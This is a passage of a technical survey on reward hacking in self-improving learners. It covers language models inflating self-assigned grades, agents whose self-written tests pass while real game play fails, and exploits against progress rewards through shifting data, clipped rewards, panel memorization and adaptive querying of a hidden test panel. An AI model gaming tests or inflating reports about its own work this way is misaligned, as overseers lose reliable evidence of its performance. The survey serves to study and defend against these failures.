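The second condition shows how much of the inflation comes from the reward. On summarization, the models' grades exceeded their accuracy by about 0.55 when the grades had no effect and by about 0.92 when they set the reward, so more than half of the larger gap was ordinary overconfidence. On the other two tasks, which have clearer right and wrong answers, the models showed little or no overconfidence when their grades had no effect.

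Using the grade as the reward also did less damage on those tasks. The gap on film reviews was only about 0.20, and Mistral still got about 75% of the arithmetic problems right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that models start inflating sooner on ambiguous tasks because honest work seems to earn less on them. Two models and three tasks are too few to test that explanation well, and Africa and Ting report no repeated runs.

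### Agents that write their own tests

In other systems, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve it, and also writes the tests used to judge whether it has improved. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied this with five Atari video games. Seven language models each spent ten rounds editing both a game-playing program and a file of tests for it. The researchers then measured the program's score in games that the model never saw.

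All 35 programs, one for each combination of model and game, ended with a self-test score of at least 0.70 out of 1, and many scored 1.00. But 15 played worse than random button presses. On Pong, six of the seven programs lost by the maximum 21 points despite self-test scores between 0.83 and 1.00. GPT-5.5's program for Seaquest scored 1.00 on its own tests but zero in the real game.

Part of the gap comes from the experiment's design. The hidden games sometimes repeated an action when the program had chosen a new one, and the models didn't know this. Even a test written in good faith could therefore have overestimated how well a program would do. But the tests also didn't stop models from discarding good work. In one Breakout run, the program's true score fell from 17.6 to 7.5, rose to 18.1 and fell to 12.2, and it passed nearly all its own tests throughout.

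Guo and colleagues prove a limit on any rule that decides whether to accept an update using only evidence the agent can see. Let α be the probability that the rule rejects a harmless update and β the probability that it accepts a harmful one. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV

where TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that harmless and harmful updates give to any pattern of evidence. The reason is that the rule accepts certain patterns of evidence, and harmful updates produce those patterns at most TV less often than harmless ones do. If TV is 0.2, a rule that rejects only 10% of harmless updates must accept at least 70% of harmful ones. The limit has force only when the two kinds of update look alike to the agent, as they do when both pass all the tests. Informative self-written tests would give a higher TV and allow a better rule.

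Their remedy, SEAL, adds a small hidden check. In each round, the system

1. runs the current program and the proposed one on fixed game situations that the agent can't see,
2. accepts the new program if its score is no more than a set margin below the current one's,
3. otherwise restores both the old program and the old tests, and
4. tells the agent only whether it accepted the change.

As with the Ladder, this keeps the number of possible feedback histories small, at most 1,024 over ten rounds. In a version that also revealed the hidden scores, five of six models did worse on Breakout and the sixth did equally well.

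All six models that Guo and colleagues tested on Breakout averaged a higher score with SEAL than without any check. Gemini-3-Flash, for example, rose from 7.9 to 30.0. On three other games, SEAL improved 9 of 12 results, left two unchanged and lowered one. But each Breakout average comes from only three runs, and the runs varied widely. The three SEAL runs of Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, the model with the highest average, spanned 52 points.

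It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the hidden check. An update may do no harm simply because the system can restore the old program, and a rule based on the agent's own tests can also restore it. Guo and colleagues compared the options twice on Breakout.

| Average final score | No check | Agent's own tests decide | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models, three runs each | 9.8 | 9.6 | 21.6 |
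| Four models, equal number of proposed updates | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |

The first row leaves out Kimi-K2.5, which ran out of time when it relied on its own tests. In that row, the hidden check appears to account for the whole gain. The second comparison gave every method the same number of attempts, and there the agent's own tests produced most of the improvement, while the hidden check added 1.5 points. This comparison is fairer, but Guo and colleagues describe it as a pilot.

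The hidden check can also accept a worse program. In a longer run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SEAL accepted an update that raised the score on the hidden situations from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the true score from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later proposals, so the worse program stayed in place. The permitted margin also lets each new program score slightly below the one before it, so small losses could add up to a large one.

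## June 2026: a proof for signed progress on a sealed panel

Rewards based on votes, confidence or self-assigned grades let the model supply part of the standard that judges it. In June 2026 Mittal and Gupta returned to Schmidhuber's idea of paying for improvement, but took the standard out of the agent's hands. The designer fixes a target distribution Q, and after each update the agent earns

r_t = E(θ_{t−1}) − E(θ_t)

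The reward is the model's true loss before the update minus its true loss after it. The reward is negative when the update makes the model worse, so Mittal and Gupta call it *signed progress*.

Suppose it rains on 80% of the days in Q, and the forecaster starts by giving rain a probability of 0.5. Her true loss is 1 bit. After a wet week she overreacts and says 0.99. Her loss rises to 1.34 bits, so she earns −0.34. She then settles on 0.8, her loss drops to 0.72, and she earns 0.62. Her total is 0.28 bits, which is how much her loss fell from start to end.

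### Why the middle cancels

For three updates, the total reward is

[E(θ₀) − E(θ₁)] + [E(θ₁) − E(θ₂)] + [E(θ₂) − E(θ₃)] = E(θ₀) − E(θ₃)

Each loss in the middle appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign. The same happens with any number of updates, so

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T = E(θ₀) − E(θ_T)

Mathematicians call this *telescoping*. The right-hand side is the model's true improvement, so the total reward equals that improvement. This holds for every policy and learning rule, even if the agent is trying to cheat.

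The cancelling depends on using one fixed loss throughout. If the loss changed between updates, the score after one update would no longer equal the score before the next, and the agent could gain reward from the difference, as it can when its own stream supplies the data. It also depends on keeping the negative rewards, since otherwise the forecaster would keep her 0.62 bits without losing the 0.34. The theorem also requires the loss to have a lower bound, E_min. The rewards cancel without this bound, but the bound caps the total reward at E(θ₀) − E_min. All of this assumes no discounting, so that early and late rewards count equally.

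The proof is one line of algebra and holds for any quantity E, so the result's usefulness depends on what E measures. The program that kept moving its forecast for a fair coin from 0.5 to 0.6 and back collected 0.58 bits every two tosses when each toss scored its own update. Under signed progress, it loses 0.03 bits when it moves to 0.6 and regains them when it moves back. The encryption exploit also fails. Schmidhuber's reward scores a growing history, and the agent gained reward from the bits needed to encode each new observation when it arrived, but a fixed target receives no new observations.

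The drawback is that the agent gets no reward for learning about anything outside Q. The designer therefore has to choose the subjects in advance, whereas Schmidhuber wanted an agent that finds its own.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Signed progress is related to the fix for the footballer's bonus, which gives each state a value and rewards the agent for the change in value between states. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) extended that fix to values that depend on everything the agent has experienced, including what it has learned. They prove that if such a value is bounded and never falls, the bonus eventually stops mattering, in the sense that a policy that maximizes task reward plus bonus does almost as well on the task as the best policy.

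They tested this on the car that must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. When the agent received a bonus for its distance from the lowest point, it learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. When the bonus was instead for increases in the greatest distance reached so far, the agent learned to reach the goal sooner than with no bonus.

For curiosity, Lidayan and colleagues suggest rewarding increases in the model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of observations. A noisy television can't keep raising that record. This reward is very close to signed progress, but when the model gets worse, its total stays the same and reflects the best model the agent has had, while the total under signed progress falls to reflect the current model.

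Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) describe an even closer forerunner, a reward called target prediction gain, in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*. After each update, they drew a new example from the target task, and the reward was the model's loss on it before the update minus its loss after. This is correct on average, but a single example gives a poor estimate of progress, and they found that the signal tends to be very noisy. Because the example changes at every step, the errors don't cancel when the rewards are summed, whereas most of them do when every model is scored on the same panel.

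### What a finite panel costs

In practice the agent's reward comes from a *sealed panel*, a test panel of n examples that the agent can't choose, alter or inspect. The agent receives the panel's scores only through a permitted channel. Ê(θ) is a model's average loss on the panel. The rewards telescope as before, so the agent's total reward is Ê(θ₀) − Ê(θ_T).

Now suppose that, for every model the agent could reach, the panel loss is within Δ_n of the true loss. The panel is most generous to the agent if it overstates the first model's loss by Δ_n and understates the last model's by the same amount. Therefore

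total reward ≤ true improvement + 2Δ_n

Mittal and Gupta call 2Δ_n the *false-positive budget* because it is the most the agent can earn beyond its true improvement. The panel may badly misjudge the models between the first and the last, but those errors cancel when the rewards are summed. The budget therefore does not depend on the number of updates, as long as the set of models the agent could reach stays the same.

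For N models fixed in advance, with losses between 0 and R, the bound that Blum and Hardt used for competitions gives

Δ_n = R √( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) )

where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Log loss has no upper limit, so the designer has to impose one. If the model may never give an outcome a probability below 1%, its loss is at most −ln 0.01, or about 4.6 in natural-log units. With R = 4.6, N = 1,000 and 95% confidence, ln(2N/δ) is ln 40,000, or 10.6. For a panel of 512 examples, Δ_n is 0.47 and the budget is 0.94. For 12,288 examples, the budget is 0.19.

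Whether that is small depends on how much there is to learn. In one of Mittal and Gupta's experiments, total progress on the sealed panel was a little over 0.7. A reward of 0.7 does not guarantee any improvement if the budget is 0.94, because the true loss could have risen by as much as 0.24. With a budget of 0.19, it guarantees a true improvement of at least 0.51. Halving the budget takes four times as many examples, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 45,000.

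These are worst-case figures, and typical errors are smaller. Mittal and Gupta measured the errors for finite sets of predictors by comparing panel losses with estimates from a larger fresh sample. The largest error shrank as n^(−0.527), close to the n^(−0.5) in the formula. Quadrupling the panel therefore cut the error by about 52%, compared with the predicted 50%. The measurements confirm how the error depends on panel size for a given set of predictors, but they don't test an agent that reacts to its scores.

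### Which models N must include

The formula needs a list of models that someone could have written down before drawing the panel. Rewarding the agent after every update is adaptive reuse of the panel, so N has to count every model the agent could have reached under any feedback, even if it tries only a few.

As with the Ladder, it is enough to count the possible histories of feedback. Sun and colleagues do this for an agent that is told only whether the system accepted its latest change. With one proposed change per round, 100 rounds allow 2¹⁰⁰ histories. Replacing 1,000 with 2¹⁰⁰ in the formula raises the budget for 12,288 examples from 0.19 to 0.50. After 1,000 rounds, the budget is 1.55, about twice the progress in Mittal and Gupta's experiment.

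The number of steps doesn't appear in the theorem, but it can still affect the result through N. The claim that a longer run has no downside is correct for an agent confined to a fixed list of 1,000 models, but misleading for one whose options multiply with every round of feedback. Sun and colleagues prove that, for one class of acceptance rules, the standard of evidence must rise as the rounds go on, or an adaptive agent will eventually get a harmful or useless change accepted.

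An infinite set of models can still be manageable if similar models have similar losses, because a finite number of representatives can then stand in for the whole set. For linear models, the logarithm of that number grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. A large neural network can have so many reachable models that the budget exceeds any possible improvement, and Mittal and Gupta say that their guarantee is then empty.

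A designer can get a much smaller budget by keeping a second panel that never influences training. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, reserve the word *audit* for evidence of this kind. They call a score that guides the system's choices a *development signal*, a definition that covers the scores from Mittal and Gupta's sealed panel because those scores are the reward. On a panel that gives no feedback, the first and last models are two fixed models, so N is 2 and the budget for 12,288 examples is 0.12 however long the run lasts. Of 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, Chen and colleagues found that 60% reported a test on tasks that had played no part in selection.

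### The most that noise can pay

For log loss, the lower bound in the theorem has a precise value. A model's expected loss has two parts:

E(θ) = H + KL(Q ‖ model)

H is the entropy of the outcomes given the information that the model receives, and it measures how much randomness would remain for a perfect forecaster. The KL term is the extra loss from imperfect forecasts. *Gibbs' inequality* states that this term is never negative, so no model's true loss can be lower than H. Mittal and Gupta call H the *entropy floor*. Subtracting it from the starting loss gives the limit on the agent's total reward:

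total reward ≤ E(θ₀) − H = KL(Q ‖ starting model)

An agent can therefore earn no more than its starting model's avoidable loss, which is the loss above the minimum set by the randomness in Q. If Q consists of fair coin tosses, that minimum is 1 bit. An agent that already gives heads a probability of 0.5 can never earn anything from them. An agent that starts at 0.99 has a loss of 3.33 bits, so it can earn 2.33 bits by correcting its forecast and nothing after that.

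The floor H applies to the true loss, but a model that has learned the particular tosses in a finite panel can score below H on that panel. Any false gain of this kind is at most 2Δ_n.

### What Lean has checked

Mittal and Gupta used Lean to prove the telescoping identity, the limit on the total reward, Gibbs' inequality and the entropy floor. They also proved a conditional form of the finite-panel bound, which assumes that the panel loss of every reachable model is within Δ of its true loss and derives the budget of 2Δ. The proof applies that assumption only to the first and last models.

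They did not formalize the argument that the assumption holds with 95% probability. It combines Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded random numbers is likely to stray from its expected value, with a sum of the failure probabilities of all N models. This is a standard textbook argument, so leaving it unformalized is no reason to doubt the result.

*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) already formalizes a more general argument of this type. It bounds the same quantity, the largest gap between a sample average and the true average over a class of functions. The bound replaces the number of models with a measure of how well the class can match random plus and minus signs, so it also covers many infinite classes. Combining the paper's library with Mittal and Gupta's theorem should give a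 complete machine-checked proof, but someone would still have to do that work. No proof of this kind can establish that a real agent has no access to its panel.

### Why a separate scheduler chooses the tasks

Signed progress measures how much the model has improved, but it doesn't determine what to study next. Mittal and Gupta leave that decision to a separate *scheduler* that uses multiplicative weights, a standard family of methods. Such a scheduler keeps a weight for each task, raises it when training on that task brings a reward, and picks tasks with higher weights more often.

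These methods also guarantee that, over a long run, the scheduler collects nearly as much reward as it would have by always choosing the best single task. But the scheduler's weights do not measure the model's performance, because they can move from one task to another while the model's loss stays the same. A designer who wants evidence of learning has to look at the sum of the signed rewards instead.

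The scheduler may also need the rewards in a different form. Graves and colleagues divided each reward by the time the example took to process, clipped values outside the 20th and 80th percentiles of past rewards, and rescaled the rest to lie between −1 and 1. This makes tasks easier to compare, but the adjusted rewards no longer telescope. Separating the two jobs lets the scheduler adjust its own copy of the rewards while the original total remains valid.

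There is also some reason to doubt that the best evidence of progress is the best guide to making it. Graves and colleagues point out that early in training a model may be unable to improve on a hard target, whatever it studies, so a reward based on the target gives the scheduler little to work with. For networks trained in the usual way, their most consistent guide was the improvement on the example that the model had just studied. They also show that this reward is biased. For small updates its expected value is

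true progress on the task + a term for how much the examples disagree

where the second term is the variance of the gradient, the direction in which each example pushes the model. The reward overpays for tasks with inconsistent examples, yet it guided training better than the more accurate alternatives.

### A comparison on grid puzzles

Mittal and Gupta compared signed progress with other rewards on puzzles made of small coloured grids. In each puzzle, a hidden rule turns an input grid into an output grid, and the solver must infer the rule from a few examples. *ARC-TGI* (Lehmann, Khushbakht et al., 2026) provides 461 short programs that generate such puzzles. Each program keeps the same type of rule and varies details such as colours, object positions and grid size. These programs suit the theorem because an experimenter can draw as many fresh examples as needed from a fixed distribution.

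The experiment used 24 of these puzzle families and added 8 families of pure noise, which a model can't learn to predict. Mittal and Gupta trained a model for 5,000 steps under each method and repeated every run with 20 random seeds. They changed only the reward the scheduler received. For comparison, they ran three baselines, which chose tasks at random, took them in turn, or trained only on the 24 learnable families. A real agent couldn't use the last baseline because it doesn't know in advance which families are noise. The accuracy figures are for what Mittal and Gupta call the active cells of the grids.

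| How the tasks were chosen | Accuracy | Training spent on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.337 | 50.4% |
| Pathak's curiosity module (ICM) | 0.346 | less than 21.9% |
| Each task in turn | 0.371 | 25.0% |
| At random | 0.376 | 25.0% |
| Signed progress | 0.387 | 21.9% |
| Learnable tasks only | 0.391 | 0% |

Signed progress beat both curiosity rewards in the table with all 20 seeds. It also beat the reward for failing to imitate a random network, by 0.016 on average and with 17 of the 20 seeds. The agent rewarded for prediction error spent half its training on noise, as expected from the noisy-TV problem.

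But random task choice, which needs no reward, is a more demanding comparison. Signed progress led it by 0.011, and Mittal and Gupta accept that the lead in accuracy is narrow. Graves and colleagues had also found random choice "a surprisingly strong benchmark". They suspect that the tasks on which a network is improving fastest dominate its updates even when tasks are chosen at random, which gives it a rough curriculum.

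Mittal and Gupta consider the smaller share of training spent on noise the more reliable result. That share is much lower than with prediction error, but only 3.1 percentage points lower than with random choice. ICM spent even less on noise and still finished 0.041 behind signed progress, so avoiding noise is not enough to make a good curriculum. The comparison with the learnable-only runs also suggests this, since signed progress came within 0.004 of them while spending more than a fifth of its training on noise. If its lead over random choice is real, most of it probably comes from how it divided its time among the learnable puzzles.

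The experiment also left little room for any method to improve on random choice. Even removing all the noise raised accuracy by only 0.015 over random choice and lowered the loss from 1.773 to 1.728. That difference of 0.045 is less than a quarter of the false-positive budget for 12,288 examples and 1,000 models. A panel of that size could confirm that a model had learned a lot, but its guarantee would be too coarse to show that one way of choosing tasks was better than another.

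## June 2026: how scoring on the agent's own stream, or ignoring its losses, inflates reward

The guarantee for signed progress requires measuring progress with one fixed loss and penalizing the agent whenever its model gets worse. The first condition takes extra computation because the model must be scored on a separate panel, and a designer may not want to apply the second when a setback is temporary. But Mittal and Gupta prove that dropping either condition lets reward grow without learning, and they measure both effects in experiments.

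Suppose the agent scores each update on whatever data it has at that moment. If L_t is the loss on the data at step t, the reward is

r_t = L_t(θ_{t−1}) − L_t(θ_t)

The next reward starts from L_{t+1}(θ_t) instead of L_t(θ_t), so the terms in the middle of the sum no longer cancel. Over T updates they leave

total reward = L₁(θ₀) − L_T(θ_T) + J₁ + J₂ + … + J_{T−1}

where J_t = L_{t+1}(θ_t) − L_t(θ_t) is the jump in loss when the data change and the model does not. With a fixed loss, every jump is zero. Otherwise the agent pays nothing when the loss jumps up, and earns a reward for bringing it down again. The total has no ceiling because the data can keep changing. The arrival costs in compression progress had the same effect.

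### A reward for chasing noise

The jumps can add up even if the agent cannot choose its data. The following example is original to this report. A program estimates the average of pure noise with mean 0 and variance 1. After each sample x, it moves its estimate w a fixed fraction η of the way towards x. Its reward is the fall in squared error on that same sample.

The update shrinks the error from x − w to (1 − η)(x − w), so the reward is

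r = (x − w)² − (1 − η)²(x − w)² = η(2 − η)(x − w)²

The average of (x − w)² is the program's true loss. It equals 1 + V, where 1 is the variance of the noise and V is the variance of the estimate. Each update keeps a fraction 1 − η of the old estimate and adds η times the new sample, so V settles where

V = (1 − η)²V + η², which gives V = η/(2 − η)

The true loss is therefore 1 + V = 2/(2 − η), and the expected reward is

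η(2 − η) × 2/(2 − η) = 2η per step

With η = 0.1, the program earns a reward of 0.2 per step indefinitely, or about 200 every 1,000 steps. Its true loss stays at 1.05, slightly above the best possible value of 1, because a learner with a fixed step size "will forever chase the noise", as Linke and colleagues write. If its first estimate was 0, which is exactly right, its predictions have become slightly worse.

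Smaller steps make the reward accumulate more slowly but don't stop it. A better learner would use the plain average of all its samples, a step of 1/t at sample t. Its expected reward for that sample is 1/t + 1/(t − 1). From the second sample to the thousandth, this adds up to 14, while the true loss falls only from 2 to 1.001. The total still grows without limit, but doubling the length of the run adds only about 1.4. Updating on the mean of 32 samples at a time also helps, cutting the reward of the program with η = 0.1 to about 0.006 per step.

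Scoring on a fresh sample removes the effect. Suppose the program learns from x, but its reward is computed on a second sample that the update did not use. The expected loss on that sample is 1 + V both before and after the update, so the expected reward is zero. The total reward over 1,000 steps would typically differ from zero by about 6.5, but it is as likely to be negative as positive, and the program can't influence it.

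Hou and colleagues conclude from their experiments that learning progress is "naturally robust to noise" as a reward for exploration. The example shows that this robustness depends on how the agent measures progress. It doesn't contradict their results, because their method estimates the expected earlier error instead of subtracting two errors on one sample.

### Same sample or fresh sample?

Graves and colleagues faced this choice in 2017 for their scheduler. *Prediction gain* is the fall in loss on the sample the network has just trained on, and it gives too much reward to tasks with inconsistent samples. *Self prediction gain* measures the fall on a second sample from the same task and is correct on average for small updates. Nearly all of the noise-chasing program's reward under prediction gain comes from the bias.

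Choosing training tasks by prediction gain had the clearest advantage over random choice on bAbI, a set of 20 types of synthetic question-answering problem, where the model learned faster and completed more tasks. Self prediction gain had the same benefits to a smaller degree. On a copying problem with 169 levels of difficulty, both methods were somewhat faster than random choice.

Graves and colleagues also tested directly whether noise would attract the scheduler. They generated text from statistical models of the King James Bible that used between 0 and 10 characters of context. Models that used more context produced more structured and predictable text. When rewarded with prediction gain, the scheduler slowly moved towards the structured text, even though prediction gain is biased towards tasks with more variable samples.

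The bias may have done so little harm for several reasons. A scheduler only compares tasks, so a bias of similar size on every task doesn't change its choice. Graves and colleagues also computed each reward on a batch of 16 or 32 sequences, which reduces the bias. The fresh-sample signal is also noisier than the biased one. But the bias did do harm in an approximation that takes less computation and uses only the size of the gradient, which did much worse than random choice on the copying problem.

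The sum of same-sample rewards is still not a measure of learning, and Graves and colleagues did not use it as one. They measured the networks' losses on independent samples, except on bAbI, where they had generated so many examples that training and test results were indistinguishable.

### Charging for the length of the model

A defender of compression progress could reply that chasing noise isn't compression, since Schmidhuber penalizes the length of the compressor. That penalty stops a program from gaining reward by storing its samples.

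But the noise-chasing program stores only one number. If it always writes its estimate to the same number of digits, its length never changes, so the penalty doesn't reduce its reward of 0.2 per step. The same is true in the long run of any penalty that depends only on the current model, because the penalties telescope and their total over a whole run can't exceed the model's growth.

What restrains the noise-chasing program is Schmidhuber's other rule, that the old and new compressors must both be scored on the whole history. Its expected total reward then settles at

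2 − 1/(2 − η)²

which is about 1.7 for η = 0.1, however long the program runs. An update that fits the latest sample usually fits the earlier ones worse, and whole-history scoring counts both effects. The two rules therefore cover different cases, with the length charge preventing memorization and the whole-history rule preventing repeated profit from the latest sample.

Penalizing length can also change how a model learns. Graves and colleagues trained some networks to minimize the length of the model plus the length of the data it encodes. Such a network should become more complex only when this shortens the encoded data by more than it lengthens the model, so they used growth in complexity as a sign of learning. With the best signal of this type, networks solved the copying problem about twice as fast as with random task choice. On bAbI, they were faster at first and then slightly slower.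 Graves and colleagues found a similar signal unreliable in networks trained without the penalty, presumably because nothing kept those networks simple when the data were uninformative.

Even with both rules, the total reward can be infinite. Viteri and colleagues study an ideal learner that has unlimited computing power and always finds the model and encoded history with the shortest combined length. They construct two description languages. In one, the learner's model is always a copy of the history so far. Each new observation makes the copy out of date, and replacing it earns at least one unit of reward, so every policy earns an infinite total. In the other, the model is always empty, and the agent earns nothing after its first update. They designed both languages to make a mathematical point, and neither resembles a practical compressor.

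Viteri and colleagues prove a second result, which doesn't depend on the language. An agent has two buttons. One reveals an unknown fact about the world, a 0 or a 1, and the other tosses a coin. After its first press, the agent sees the resulting digit repeated forever. The two kinds of history look alike, so a compressor without information about which button is which gives them the same expected score. They prove that under at least one arrangement of the buttons, a policy that earns the maximum reward starts with the coin and never learns the fact. Compression progress can show that the data have a pattern, but not whether the pattern is about anything the designer cares about.

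### Choosing the data

An agent that also selects its data can produce the jumps deliberately. Mittal and Gupta prove this with a model that has two adjustable numbers. The loss on the sealed panel depends only on the first number, and the loss on the agent's stream depends only on the second. A policy that improves the second number while letting the first get worse earns a positive reward at every step, although its true loss does not fall.

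For example, suppose the correct value of each number is 1. The first starts at 1 and the second at 0, and the loss is the squared error. Each update moves the second number halfway to its correct value and the first 0.1 further from its own. After four updates, the stream loss has fallen from 1 to 0.004, so the agent has received a reward of 0.996, while its true loss has risen from 0 to 0.16. A neural network can behave this way because it uses the same weights for many purposes, so training it on one task can make it worse at another.

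In this version the total can't exceed 1, because the stream has a fixed loss. The limit disappears if the agent can switch streams. Suppose the correct value of the second number is 1 in one room and −1 in another. An agent that has just learned the value in the first room enters the second with a squared error of 4 and earns 4 by learning the new value. It then goes back and earns another 4. The reward never counts the increase in error from 0 to 4, because it happens when the agent changes rooms, not during an update.

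Whether a learner finds such a trick depends on how it is trained. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender system scored on how well it predicts users' clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its audience to one that is easier to predict. In their minimal test of the second route, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round. This adds more than 0.25 to the current squared error but makes the next round easier to predict.

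Learners almost never found this trick under ordinary training, but they often did under population-based training when the population was large. This method trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with altered copies of the best, so it also favours learners that benefit from their own earlier false predictions. In a simulated news service, population-based training made recommendations accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. Within a few hundred steps, the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of user. Regularly moving the learners between copies of the environment largely fixed the problem in the minimal test but did not work well in the news simulation.

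So a plain predictor may not exploit this kind of opportunity, because its training never connects a prediction with its later effects. A reinforcement learner that maximizes its future progress rewards lacks this protection because its training is designed to make that connection.

Mittal and Gupta compared the two ways of scoring on their grid puzzles, using streams with three levels of bias, k = 0, 0.5 and 1.

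| Bias of the stream | Progress scored on the stream | Progress on the sealed panel |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0 and k = 0.5 | 29.0 to 30.0 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| k = 1 | not given | slightly negative |

At the two lower levels, the stream score overstated progress by a factor of about 40. The figure of 29 can't be a fall in any one fixed loss, because the loss in these experiments can't exceed about 4.6. The inflation was just as large at k = 0 as at k = 0.5, so a biased stream can't be its main cause. Small jumps from one set of training data to the next would be enough to cause it, since 29 spread over the 5,000 training steps is only about 0.006 per step. The strongest bias stopped the model from improving on the panel at all.

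### Counting only the gains

A sealed panel does not help if the designer replaces negative rewards with zero. The reward is then *clipped progress*:

r_t = the larger of 0 and E(θ_{t−1}) − E(θ_t)

Mittal and Gupta's counterexample is a model that alternates between a better state and a worse one. It gets no penalty when it gets worse and earns the full difference each time it recovers. If it rains on 80% of days, the forecaster's true loss is 0.72 bits when she says 0.8 and 1.34 bits when she says 0.99. The table shows what she earns by switching between the two forecasts. The last column uses the size of the change regardless of its sign.

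| Change of forecast | Signed | Clipped | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.8 to 0.99 | −0.62 | 0 | 0.62 |
| From 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total after 1,000 changes | 0 | 309 | 618 |

She ends with the same forecast she started with. Under clipped progress, an agent that has learned everything it can has a reason to forget some of it and relearn it.

Clipping can inflate reward even if the agent doesn't forget on purpose. The noise-chasing program's estimate wanders around the correct value, so its true loss keeps rising and falling slightly. If the noise follows a bell curve and η = 0.1, clipping gives the program about 15 units of reward per 1,000 steps, even when the designer can measure the true loss exactly. Without clipping, the total over the same period would stay close to zero.

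Mittal and Gupta computed both rewards for a model that cycled between states. The signed total averaged −0.072, so the model ended slightly worse than it began, while the clipped total averaged 1.417. The clipped total was higher in all 20 runs. The size of the gap means little by itself, because it grows with the number of cycles.

A safer way to avoid negative rewards is to reward only new records, as Lidayan and colleagues suggest. The forecaster's record is 0.72 bits, so she gets no reward for returning to it.

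### Why some designers drop the sign

Several robotics researchers have deliberately chosen absolute progress. *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (2013) divides a robot's possible goals into regions and defines the interest of each region as the absolute change in the robot's competence there. If the robot gets worse in a region, that region's interest rises and the robot returns to practise there. *Accuracy-based Curriculum Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the same measure to prevent forgetting. It tests the agent on ten target positions every 1,000 steps at each required level of accuracy, then compares the latest three scores with the three before them.

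*CURIOUS* (2018) shows this working in a simulated robot that learned several skills at once. In one run, its competence at one skill dropped after about 80,000 episodes, which raised the absolute progress for that skill, and the robot practised it more often. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of agents that set their own goals, lists many systems that use absolute progress in this way.

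Absolute progress is a sensible way to choose what to practise next, because a skill that is getting worse needs attention. Clipped progress would stay at zero until the skill began to recover, and signed progress would steer the robot away from it. But if absolute progress is also used to reward a policy that can plan ahead, the policy would get the most reward by repeatedly gaining and losing skills, and would collect twice as much as under clipping. A designer can avoid this by giving the scheduler absolute progress and using the signed total to record what the agent has learned.

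Dropping the sign can also distort what the agent chooses to learn, even when it never forgets anything. Viteri and colleagues describe sixteen equally likely worlds that differ in four yes-or-no facts. One action reveals all four facts at once. Another reveals only three, one at a time. Suppose the reward at each step is the total change in the agent's probabilities for the sixteen worlds, counting rises and falls alike. The first action earns 1.875, while the second earns 1 for each fact, for a total of 3. The agent therefore prefers to learn less, and still does if each reward counts for 10% less than the one before. Information gain, measured in bits, gives 4 for the first action and 3 for the second, because its expected total depends only on how much uncertainty the agent removes, regardless of the number of steps.

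*Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) argues that a model can be learning while its loss stays flat or temporarily rises. This is a reasonable objection to keeping the sign, because signed progress would be zero or negative during those periods, as if the model had stopped learning or unlearned something. The paper instead proposes a signal based on changes in the model's parameters.

Without discounting, a temporary rise in loss doesn't lower the agent's total reward, because the later fall fully offsets it. With discounting, the later fall counts for less than the rise, so the agent may avoid a difficult stage of learning that would have been worthwhile. Basing the reward on changes in the parameters avoids this problem, but the reward is then no longer tied to a fixed loss. The noise-chasing program changes its one parameter at every step and never learns anything, so a reward based on parameter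 changes needs some other way to distinguish useful changes from useless ones.

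## 2026: high-capacity models and agents that reuse a test panel

Scoring every update on one fixed panel and keeping the negative rewards blocks the exploits that depend on a changing stream or on clipping. But the agent can still earn up to the false-positive budget, 2Δ_n, without improving, where Δ_n is the gap between panel loss and true loss. If the agent can reach a model that has memorized the panel, this gap can be nearly as large as the true loss, and the theorem, though still true, no longer rules anything out.

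### A model that memorizes the panel

Suppose the forecaster's panel is 200 days from old records, and she memorizes the weather on each one. Her panel loss falls almost to zero, but she has learned nothing about other dates, and if she forecasts those with the same confidence, she will often be badly wrong. Mittal and Gupta prove that this can happen whenever a class of models can fit arbitrary answers on the panel while predicting badly elsewhere.

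A bigger panel doesn't help against such a class, as the finite-class formula shows. To memorize any set of n yes-or-no answers, the agent must be able to reach a model for each of the 2ⁿ possible answer sheets, so N is at least 2ⁿ. For a large panel, the budget is then

2Δ_n = 2R √( ln(2 × 2ⁿ/δ) / (2n) ) ≈ 2R √( (ln 2)/2 ) ≈ 1.18R

where R is the highest loss that an item can have. The panel size cancels because each extra item doubles the number of answer sheets. No model's loss can fall by more than R, so a budget of 1.18R allows the agent to earn the largest possible reward without learning anything.

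Mittal and Gupta tested the extreme case by training a model directly on a panel of 24 items. Its progress was +2.39 on the panel and −1.50 on fresh items, so the reward would have indicated rapid learning while the model was getting worse. The reward exceeded the true improvement by about 3.9, so Δ_n was at least 1.9 for the models within reach. They leaked the panel on purpose, so the result measures how much damage a leak could do.

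### Learning the panel from its scores

An agent can also fit a panel without seeing its items, as in the earlier attack that took a majority vote among random guesses. Mittal and Gupta ran a similar attack on a progress reward, using a simplified puzzle with a single cell and a panel of 200 items. The attacker made 8,000 queries and used the panel score from each one to choose its next update.

An attacker can exploit exact scores by changing the model's answer for one narrow kind of input. If the panel contains an item of that kind and the new answer fits it better, the average loss drops slightly and the attacker keeps the change. With 8,000 queries and 200 items, the attacker can make 40 attempts per item.

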